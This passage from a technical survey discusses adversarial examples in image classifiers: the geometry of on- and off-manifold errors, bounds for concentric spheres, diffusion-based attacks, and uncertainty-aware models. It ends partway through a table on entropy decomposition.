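Here $n$ is the number of input dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. The $O$ means the bound holds up to a constant factor. The error rate is the only property of the classifier that affects the bound.

To see why it holds, we can compare error sets of the same size on the sphere. An isoperimetric inequality implies that the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is largest when the errors form a single round cap, so it is enough to work out that distance for a cap.

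On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a latitude of about 78.5 degrees, and a point on the equator is 1.27 radii from it in a straight line. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, almost all points lie near the equator. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so its height above or below the equator is typically about $1/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.045$. The heights of random points nearly follow a normal curve with that standard deviation, so the cap containing the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations up, at a height of about 0.10. A point on the equator needs to move only about that far to reach it.

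Gilmer and colleagues approximate the largest possible mean distance as $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt n$. For $n = 500$, this gives about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer therefore only slightly more than doubles this distance.

They also trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of various sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance to an error was close to this limit. On this dataset, then, the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

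### Accurate on average, wrong along most axes

Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler model that shows how a classifier can be this accurate and still have errors nearby. It has one hidden layer, which squares its values, and its rule reduces to

$$\text{answer "outer" if } \sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1,$$

where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input and the numbers $\alpha_i$ depend on the learned weights. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid. It separates the spheres perfectly only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If one of them is above 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere along that axis, and if one is below 0.59, it bulges through the outer sphere.

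This model found a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. When it was trained on a million points, most of the 500 $\alpha_i$ values fell outside the permitted range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all the axes, so the sum depends mainly on the average of the $\alpha_i$, and values that are too high offset those that are too low.

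For example, suppose half of the $\alpha_i$ are 1.2 and the other half 0.4, so every one is wrong. Their average is 0.8, so the sum is close to 0.8 for a random inner point and close to $0.8 \times 1.69 = 1.35$ for a random outer point, and the classifier labels both correctly. Fewer than one random point in a trillion would be misclassified. But an attacker can move a point so that more of its squared length lies along the axes with $\alpha_i = 1.2$. An inner point reaches the boundary when those axes account for three quarters of its squared length, since $1.2 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 1$. This takes a move of only about 0.26 from a typical starting point.

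Training can introduce such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started the model from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. The loss is lower when the model is confident on typical points, and those points don't show which individual axes are wrong.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier that decides whether a point is on the inner or outer sphere by measuring its length, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost perfectly accurate on random points, but an attacker can fool it on any outer point by moving the point along the sphere until enough of its length is in the ignored coordinates. With a threshold of 1.15, a typical outer point has to move about 0.44. The attack fails on the inner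 sphere because ignoring coordinates can only make a point seem shorter, and so more clearly inner.

### Limits of the sphere result

Theorem 5.1 applies only to classifiers that already make errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, note that a threshold at radius 1.15 classifies both spheres perfectly and withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15, on or off the manifold. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) therefore wrongly describes the spheres as a case where even an optimal classifier has adversarial examples.

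Related theorems cover perfect classifiers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises results for points spread evenly over spheres, balls and cubes. However these points are divided into a few sizeable classes, most of them lie close to another class. But when a perturbation moves a point into another class under a perfect classifier, the point's true class changes too, so it isn't an adversarial example under the definition of Stutz and colleagues.

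The bound also depends on the data being spread evenly in hundreds of directions, and images are not. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues cut the image space along the direction in which the digits vary most to construct an error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies at a mean $L_2$ distance of 6.59 from the digits overall. A 1% error rate on MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be close. An ordinary network had a test error of 0.7% and a mean distance of 1.3 to its errors, while an adversarially trained network had a test error of 1.4% but an estimated mean distance of 5.0. The perturbations could leave the manifold, so these distances don't measure how far away the nearest on-manifold errors were.

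The dimension of the manifold also matters. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the sphere experiment in 100 dimensions, the mean distance rose to about 0.7, and at low enough dimensions the attack found no errors. In 20 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere begins at a height of about 0.5, five times as high as in 500 dimensions. Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at between 13 and 43. The sphere results prove that on-manifold errors can surround correctly classified points, but the same geometry is probably not the main reason image classifiers fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also says the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

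### On-manifold errors and test error

For images, the best evidence on how on-manifold errors relate to ordinary mistakes comes from Stutz and colleagues. They trained five networks at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images, and attacked each network in two ways. One attack changed the pixels freely, and the other moved the image along the true or learned manifold.

As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the on-manifold attack both fell, but the success rate of the ordinary attack hardly changed. For simple fully connected networks, the ordinary attack's success rate stayed near 100% whatever the test error. The pattern also held for two standard image architectures and for other attacks, although it was less clear for transfer attacks, which succeeded much less often. With adversarial training, however, the success rate of ordinary attacks did vary with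 test error.

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. Such an image could have appeared in the test set, and the attack finds it more efficiently. Ordinary adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution, so learning that distribution better won't necessarily remove them.

On-manifold adversarial examples are classifier errors, but test error may still be a poor guide to how easily an attacker can find one. Test error measures how much of the manifold the classifier gets wrong, while attack success measures how much of it is close enough to an error for an attacker to reach. On the spheres, test error was too small to detect, yet typical points were still within reach of an error. On FONTS, test error and attack success may have fallen together because the manifolds have only six dimensions, so rare errors can be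 far from most images.

The relationship was weaker on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the learned manifold, because the examples their decoder produced were not close enough to real generalisation errors. If some of the failures come from flaws in the decoder, more training images may not remove them.

They also tried training on on-manifold adversarial examples. For each training image with latent code $z_n$ and label $y_n$, the attacker chooses the worst change $\zeta$ to the code, and training adjusts the weights $w$ to reduce the resulting loss:

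$$\min_w \sum_n \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n + \zeta); w),\, y_n\big)$$

Training on on-manifold adversarial examples lowered test error considerably on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoder matched the data less well. It returned on both when the attacker chose shifts, shears, rotations and changes of scale instead of using the decoder. Random transformations of the same kinds helped less. Using a single decoder for all classes slightly raised test error on FONTS and EMNIST, because too many of its examples changed their true class.

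On-manifold training did not make the networks more robust to ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training did, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy.

### Errors found with diffusion models

Newer attacks replace these decoders with diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a common method in which the attacker runs this process backwards to turn a photograph into a latent code, changes the code to raise the classifier's loss, and generates the image again. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent codes used by Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) applies the idea to disease classifiers and requires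 the altered X-ray to preserve the original anatomy.

Diffusion models can also produce images off the data manifold. A Stable Diffusion code can contain 16,384 numbers, hundreds of times the estimated dimension of ImageNet, so it can encode changes that no photograph would contain. Collins and colleagues tested the simplest diffusion attack, which pushes the image towards a wrong class at each denoising step. The resulting images differed from those generated without the push only by an ordinary small perturbation. They suggest that the diffusion model pulls the image towards the manifold while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest error, so it ends up just off the manifold.

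Their own method, NatADiff, is designed to avoid this in two ways. It averages the classifier's output over rotated, cropped and otherwise transformed copies of the image, because small perturbations tend to lose their effect after these changes. It also steers the generator with a prompt that names both the true class and a similar wrong one, so that the image includes visible features of the wrong class. They generated 2,000 images with gradients from ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and tested them on other classifiers as well. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier misclassified.

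| Images | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 99.4 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Simple diffusion attack | 99.9 | 42.5 | 38.7 | 29.7 |
| NatADiff | 99.3 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 45.3 |

ViT-H, a large transformer, misclassified the PGD images no more often than unaltered photographs, but it misclassified 45% of the NatADiff images. This is consistent with the idea that different classifiers learn the same misleading cues from real images, whereas errors just off the manifold are specific to one network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the prompt determines the "true" class, and if an image shows both a burger and a banana, "banana" is not clearly a mistake. NatADiff also creates new images instead of slightly changing existing ones, so its results don't show that the errors are close to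 real photographs.

The images in the table did not resemble natural errors especially closely either. Collins and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower means more similar, to compare them with ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify. NatADiff scored 95.9 and the simple diffusion attack 92.7. A version of NatADiff that targeted random wrong classes scored 77.3, but its images were less like ordinary ImageNet photographs.

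*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) provides an indirect test of whether such images are on the manifold. It passes them through DiffPure, a defence that regenerates each image with a diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations. A pixel-based attack became noticeably less successful, while two diffusion-based attacks kept most of their success. One of these was the simple attack that Collins and colleagues think ends just off the manifold, so either their explanation is incomplete or an off-manifold image can remain adversarial after DiffPure. The experiments also suggest that some diffusion-generated images may have drifted from their intended meaning.

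Asking people what the images show is a more direct check, but *SCOOTER* (2025) found that many papers on attacks of this kind either skip image quality or measure it only with automated scores. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeatedly made random changes to latent codes and kept the most promising ones until the classifier made an error. Two people then judged each image. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion with the larger of two step sizes. An image counts as recognisable if both people thought it belonged to one of the task's classes.

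| Task | Misclassified images | Recognisable | Recognisable and still in the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 35 | 12 (14%) |
| Street-view house numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 87 | 54 | 37 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 87 | 82 | 46 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 73 | 73 | 63 (86%) |

On the two digit tasks, most of the apparent errors were therefore on images that were unrecognisable or whose true class had changed. Older generators did no better on CIFAR-10, where only 4 of 39 images from one and 5 of 69 from another passed both checks. On every task, though, some errors passed both checks, and for pizza most did. A person cannot tell for certain by looking whether an image is on the manifold, since a recognisable pizza may still have faint textures that no camera would record.

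## How accuracy falls as each kind of perturbation grows

Classifiers make errors both on and off the data manifold. An attacker who can change an image by at most ε can exploit only the errors within that distance. In ordinary networks, errors off the manifold are usually several times closer to a typical image than errors on it, mainly because many more directions lead off the manifold than along it.

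### Why short steps off the manifold work

Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting is possible because the data don't constrain a classifier along directions in which they don't vary. The more such directions there are, the smaller the perturbation that causes an error can be.

An invented example illustrates the effect. Two classes sit at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ on a line, and every input has $k$ further coordinates $z_1, \dots, z_k$ that are zero for all the data. A linear classifier computes a logit, a score whose sign determines the class:

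$$s = 2x + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_k z_k$$

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Since the $z_j$ are always zero, the weights $w_j$ keep their random starting values, which we take to have a typical size of 0.1. These weights don't affect the training loss or the test accuracy.

A point at $x = 1$ has a logit of 2. Moving it along the line lowers the logit by 2 per unit, so it reaches the boundary after a distance of 1. Off the line, an attacker can change all $k$ coordinates at once, each in proportion to its weight. This lowers the logit by about $0.1\sqrt{k}$ per unit, so the distance to the boundary is

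$$\frac{2}{0.1\sqrt{k}} = \frac{20}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

That is 2 for $k = 100$, 1 for $k = 400$ and 0.2 for $k = 10{,}000$. A small move along any single perpendicular direction does little harm, since a point would have to move about 20 units to change class. Random noise also does little harm, because its effects mostly cancel, as in the FGSM example.

If the points of each class are spread along the line in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy falls gradually instead of all at once. The table gives the percentage of points that the classifier still assigns to their original class.

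| Length of perturbation | Along the line | Off it, $k = 100$ | Off it, $k = 400$ | Off it, $k = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 95.2 |
| 0.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The classifier's boundary at $x = 0$ matches the true boundary, so a point that crosses it along the line changes its true class. The decline along the line is therefore not a real loss of accuracy, and this classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples. The other columns do show errors if we assume that moving off the line leaves the true class unchanged.

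An attacker who can move in any direction combines on-manifold and off-manifold movement. With $k = 10{,}000$, the shortest path to the boundary has a length of 0.196, and its component perpendicular to the manifold is 98% as long as the whole path. Stutz and colleagues measured attacks on real networks and found that they were also nearly perpendicular to the manifold.

Errors off the manifold can therefore be close simply because the codimension is high. A 20-dimensional manifold of CIFAR-10 images would have 3,052 perpendicular directions, and with that many, the distance in the example is 0.36. On the concentric spheres, errors were instead close because the manifold itself had hundreds of dimensions.

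### From the example to trained networks

The example keeps the weights at 0.1 however many there are. Standard initialisation gives them a variance of $1/d$ for $d$ inputs, so they get smaller as $d$ grows. The perpendicular weights then have a combined length of about 1 for any large $k$, and the $L_2$ distance to the boundary stays near 2. But as $k$ grows, the attacker can spread that distance over more coordinates. If the weights are all the same size, each coordinate has to change by $2/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.2 for $k = 100$ and 0.02 for $k = 10{,}000$. A change of 0.02 is below 8/255, the usual $L_\infty$ limit for CIFAR-10.

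Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer. Their data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, with $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions perpendicular to it, and only the first layer's weights change in training. As in the example, the perpendicular parts of these weights never move from their starting values. If $a$ of the $m$ hidden units are active for an input, then with high probability the slope of the network's output in the perpendicular directions is at least

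$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{a}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}}.$$

With half the units active and 3,052 of 3,072 directions perpendicular, this is about 0.5. The bound depends on the proportion of perpendicular directions rather than their number, because standard initialisation shrinks the weights.

Melamed and colleagues also proved that a label-changing perturbation exists, since a steep slope at one point doesn't guarantee that the class changes nearby. The perturbation's direction is the same for every input, and only the required length varies. This theorem requires many more perpendicular directions than hidden units. With 3,052 such directions, it covers networks of at most eight hidden units. Its constants are also loose. When a quarter of the units are active with the right sign and the output is 2, the bound on the length is about 90, but no perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image can be longer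 than about 55. The theorem shows how the distance scales, but it can't be used to predict the distance for a real classifier.

If leftover starting weights cause the problem, as they argue, smaller starting weights should reduce it, but only off the manifold. They tested this by training three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor moved the decision boundary further away in directions perpendicular to the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, has a similar effect in their theory and small experiments.

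Haldar and colleagues object that leftover weights cannot be the main cause, because their influence fades as training continues. In the invented example, the weight on $x$ keeps growing while the others stay fixed. When that weight reaches 20, the distance to the boundary for $k = 10{,}000$ has risen from 0.2 to 2, while the distance along the line is still 1. Real training stops long before that. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the classifier becomes more confident, so with a fixed learning rate, the weight takes tens of millions of times as many steps to grow from 2 to 20 as it takes to reach 2.

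In their own model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset in all the input directions. The offsets help to identify a cluster's class, so training changes the weights in the directions perpendicular to the manifold to make use of them. For a network trained to convergence, they derive upper limits on the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its prediction. As the gap between the input dimension and the data's dimension grows, the limit for off-manifold perturbations levels off in $L_2$ but falls towards zero in $L_\infty$. In $L_2$, the limit for on-manifold perturbations is similar to the off-manifold limit or slightly smaller, so the theorem doesn't show that off-manifold perturbations are always shorter. The off-manifold attack in their proof also moves a point towards the offsets of the other class, which is not quite the same as moving it into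 empty space.

In their simulations, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. The two theories are compatible, since weights left over from initialization matter when the data are exactly flat, and learned weights matter when the perpendicular directions carry some signal. Real images are probably closer to the second case. For example, Xiao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with weight decay, and its accuracy still fell to 5.4% under PGD.

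To test the effect of the dimension gap on images, Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits, which added inputs but no information. As the border grew, the $L_2$ perturbation needed to lower accuracy shrank and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. Going from 64 by 64 to 320 by 320 pixels raised the number of inputs from 12,288 to 307,200, while one estimate of the data's dimension rose only from 20.9 to 22.8. The networks for larger images were more vulnerable at the same $L_\infty$ limit, but that limit allows an $L_2$ perturbation five times as large at 320 by 320 as at 64 by 64. By contrast, Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging MNIST digits did not make a linear classifier visibly more vulnerable.

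If a lack of training data off the manifold is the cause, adding such data should help. *Distance Learner* (Chetan and Kwatra, 2022) created training points by moving each example a short way along the manifold and then a known distance away from it. The network predicts how far an input is from each class's manifold and chooses the closest class. On a version of the concentric spheres, it was about as robust as an adversarially trained network. This supports the explanation, although finding directions perpendicular to the manifold is far easier for spheres than for photographs.

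### A boundary that follows the data

The example has a straight boundary that crosses the manifold. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* proposes that a trained network's boundary instead runs alongside the manifold for most of its extent. In the paper's simulation, red and blue patches alternate like a chessboard on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. The network's boundary was closer to a second sheet lying almost on top of the first, dipping just below the red patches and rising just above the blue ones, than to a set of vertical walls between the patches.

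Training forms this boundary in two phases. In the first, "clinging", the boundary quickly moves close to the whole manifold. In the second, "dimpling", it bends slightly to the correct side of each group of training examples. If the logit changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough for confident answers. An attacker then has to move an image only a short distance in that direction to cross the boundary.

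Here training creates the steep slope, rather than leaving it over from the starting weights. The two- and three-dimensional experiments fixed the constant coordinate at 0.5 instead of 0, so training could change its weight. The evidence for larger networks is less direct. During the training of a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, but the distance alone isn't enough to tell whether the boundary follows the manifold.

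A second experiment compared PGD attacks whose steps could move in any direction, only along an approximate manifold, or only perpendicular to it. Each attack stopped as soon as the class changed. The table gives the average $L_2$ distance for the on-manifold attack and compares both restricted attacks with the unrestricted one. The "random directions" column is calculated for comparison. If the manifold's $k$ dimensions were random directions among the $n$ input dimensions, restricting an attack on a nearly linear classifier to them would make the shortest path to another class about $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as long.

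| Dataset | On-manifold distance | Relative to unrestricted PGD | Expected for random directions | Off-manifold, relative to unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 3.64 | 7.0 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.87 | 6.23 | 4.9 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 0.849 | 5.70 | 6.5 | 1.02 |

Preventing the attacker from moving along the manifold barely lengthened the perturbation, but preventing movement off the manifold made it four to six times longer. Most of this difference comes from the number of available directions. On MNIST, the manifold directions were about twice as useful to the attacker as random ones would have been. They were slightly more useful than random directions on ImageNet and less useful on CIFAR-10.

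The CIFAR-10 figure is also the least reliable. The on-manifold attack took steps ten times as long as the other attacks did, or 1.2 per step on CIFAR-10. An attack that stops only after crossing the boundary can overshoot by most of a step, and the average distance was just 1.87. The approximate manifolds were rough too, and some on-manifold changes could eventually alter the true class. For example, one attack turned a 7 into a 1 by shortening its upper bar.

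The dimpled model also predicts that adversarial training would mainly deepen the dimples. This would move the boundary further away perpendicular to the manifold but change its distance along the manifold much less.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

The nearest boundary is only part of what surrounds an image. Salvatore and colleagues looked at the whole set of inputs to which a network assigns a given class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the probability of that class until it passed the threshold. They then measured how many directions the samples spread into, using the participation ratio:

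$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$th principal direction. If the variance is equal in three directions and zero in all the others, the ratio is 3.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. On ImageNet, the set for one class spread into more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave a similar result, even for a prompt made of random letters. The samples from these networks looked like noise.

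Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of image space that every image must be close to it. In a toy model, the set is a filled $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in $D$-dimensional space, and each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random point. For $D = 3072$, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one, which correspond to distances of about 22 and 7. Even a distance of 7 is four times the $L_2$ length of a full-strength CIFAR-10 attack, so the model explains the trend but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

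They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets that were further from random starting images, with average squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the value for natural images. A network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class. In one with 71% robust accuracy, the ratio for deer was only 80, and some of the samples were recognisable deer.

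This correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. For any continuous classifier, the set of confidently classified inputs strictly has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the probability above 0.9. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, and they began as noise, which spreads evenly in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so the ratio must be high. The measured dimension and the distance therefore partly measure the same thing. Adversarial training could also affect both by pushing the boundary away from images, even if dimension has no causal role. The results still show that, in ordinary networks, almost any point in image space is close to an input that the network confidently assigns to a given class.

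### Six uncertainty-aware models

The experiments so far used single networks without uncertainty estimates. Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, compared the accuracy of six models designed to provide such estimates:

- a Bayesian neural network, which averages predictions over a probability distribution of weights;
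- SWAG, which approximates such a distribution from the weights that a network passes through late in training;
- a deep ensemble of separately trained networks;
- Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats a prediction while switching off random units;
- DUQ and SNGP, two single-network methods designed to become less certain with distance from the training data.

In the toy dataset, clusters from two classes lie mainly along a horizontal line in a plane, so horizontal shifts keep points on the manifold and vertical shifts move them off it. As the average size of the shift was increased in stages, all six models lost accuracy at similar rates under horizontal shifts, but at different rates under vertical ones.

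Penrod and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the boundaries. The networks in a deep ensemble agree near the data but have different boundaries away from the line. A point that moves off the line may cross some of these boundaries but not others, so the average prediction often stays correct. DUQ has only one boundary, so it lacks this protection. The results for SWAG, the Bayesian network and Monte Carlo dropout depended heavily on the random starting point, so their order is uncertain.

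Each shift had a random size around the chosen value and was equally likely to be positive or negative, so it could move a point away from the nearest boundary. The models would probably have lost accuracy faster under a real attack, in which an optimiser chooses the direction. The plane also has only one perpendicular direction, so it cannot show how small effects add up across many directions when the codimension is high.

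The six models' similar decline in accuracy along the line also doesn't show that they share the same on-manifold weaknesses. A large horizontal shift can carry a point into a cluster of the other class, where its original label is wrong. Six perfect classifiers would all change their predictions at the same places and so produce identical declining curves.

On MNIST, Penrod and colleagues used a transfer attack. For each model, they trained an ordinary network to imitate its predictions, ran an $L_2$ version of PGD on the imitation, and gave the altered digits to the original model. They adjusted the settings so that the attack fooled each imitation to a similar degree.

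| Model | Accuracy on altered digits | Average $L_2$ length of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 90.2% | 2.70 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.4% | 3.30 |
| SNGP | 85.5% | 4.18 |
| DUQ | 43.5% | 8.74 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.9% | 10.92 |
| SWAG | 37.8% | 12.41 |

The accuracies range from 37.8% to 90.4%, but the perturbations differed in size between models. The two most accurate models had the smallest perturbations, with average lengths of 2.70 and 3.30, while SWAG, the least accurate, had the largest, at 12.41, so ranking the models by accuracy could be misleading. A few comparisons are still valid, such as the deep ensemble being twice as accurate as DUQ despite larger perturbations. But we can't tell from these figures whether the ensemble has an advantage over the Bayesian network.

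The longest perturbations are also very large for MNIST. A typical digit has an $L_2$ length of about 9.4, so a perturbation of length 10.92 could erase it completely. The ensemble's high accuracy suggests that most digits stayed legible, but at that size we can be less sure that each digit still belongs to its original class. Since these were transfer attacks, even 90% accuracy is weak evidence of how the Bayesian network would perform against an attacker with access to its gradients.

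### When on-manifold attacks appear stronger

Several of these experiments suggest that networks are harder to fool with perturbations along the manifold, but Xiao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They compared PGD on pixels with PGD on the latent code of a generative model, and also tested networks trained on examples from one or both attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

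| Training | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, latent attack | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, latent attack | ImageNet, pixel attack | ImageNet, latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pixel attacks | 95.5 | 15.5 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Latent attacks | 2.1 | 96.8 | 3.2 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Both | 95.7 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 28.5 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

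For ordinary networks, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, and by just two percentage points. It was much stronger against networks trained on pixel attacks, but that training had covered only the pixel attack. Against networks trained on latent attacks, the pixel attack was stronger. The clearest result is that training against either attack gives little protection against the other. The dimpled model would predict this if pixel attacks mostly leave the manifold and latent attacks mostly follow it.

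The budgets also make a direct comparison harder. On CIFAR-10, the pixel attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, while the latent attack could change the latent code by up to 0.1. The corresponding limits were 0.3 and 1 on MNIST, and 4/255 and 0.02 on ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent limits based on the quality of the generated images. A latent limit has no fixed equivalent in pixels, because the decoder may stretch some changes much more than others. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from encoding and decoding the image, which alters it slightly even without an attack.

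Unequal budgets can reverse a comparison between attacks. In the invented example with $k = 10{,}000$ and all points at −1 or 1, each point is 0.2 from the nearest error off the line and 1 from the boundary along it. If the pixel attacker has a limit of 0.15, the pixel attack never succeeds. If the latent attacker has a limit of 0.1 and the decoder multiplies distances along the line by 12, the latent attack can move every point by 1.2, which is enough to change every prediction. An experimenter who kept the old labels would then report that on-manifold attacks are far stronger, even though the off-manifold route to the boundary is one fifth as long.

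In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by giving both attacks the same $L_2$ limit. They restricted one attack to the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. The high-variance attack was more effective, reducing an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, compared with 22% for the low-variance attack. When PGD could use all 3,072 directions, accuracy fell to about 5%.

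This is consistent with the codimension explanation. In the invented example, one direction along the line is also much more effective than one perpendicular direction, and leaving the line is easier only because there are thousands of perpendicular directions. The experiment removed that advantage by giving each attack 500 directions. With so many directions, the first attack could also leave the manifold.

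Their theoretical analysis supports the usual view that ordinary attacks go off the manifold. It models the data with a bell-shaped density and calculates how much a perturbation raises the model's loss. A shift of length $t$ from the centre, in a direction where the data have variance $\lambda$, raises the loss by $t^2/(2\lambda)$. A shift of 0.1 therefore raises it by 0.005 when the variance is 1, but by 50 when the variance is 0.0001, so an attacker who maximises this loss will favour directions in which the data barely vary. However, the loss measures how improbable an input is, and an improbable input isn't necessarily misclassified.

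Even when both attacks are measured in the same norm, the comparison depends on which norm is used. In the dimpled-manifold experiment, on-manifold perturbations for MNIST had an average length of 3.68. A perturbation of that length could change about 14 pixels completely from black to white, which would make its $L_\infty$ size 1. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over all 784 pixels would change each by only 0.13. An $L_\infty$ limit therefore restricts changes to a few strokes much more than faint noise.

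Both norms also assign large sizes to some harmless changes to photographs. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by 0.05, shifting a CIFAR-10 image sideways by one pixel produces a perturbation of $L_2$ length about 2.8, more than the 1.74 of a full-strength attack at 8/255. A person would hardly notice the shift, and the image would stay on the manifold. The usual pixel limits allow many off-manifold inputs but exclude most of the on-manifold inputs that people would consider equally similar to the original.

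## What epistemic uncertainty measures and where it rises

Ordinary attacks mostly push images off the data manifold, so a detector based on epistemic uncertainty works only if that uncertainty is high there, which is the second premise of the detection argument. The usual test compares several models that all fit the training data and treats their disagreement about an image as the epistemic uncertainty.

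### Splitting the entropy

Suppose $M$ models, called members, each assign class probabilities $p_m$ to the same image, and let $\bar p$ be their average. Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over the classes:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability. With natural logarithms, its maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. Smith and Gal use the standard split of the averaged prediction's entropy into two parts:

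$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and it estimates the aleatoric part. Mutual information is how much we would expect to learn about the model's weights from the image's label. If all members predict the same probabilities, learning the label gives no evidence for one over another, so the mutual information is zero.

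Three cases with two members and two classes, A and B, show what each quantity picks up.

| Probability of A from each member | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
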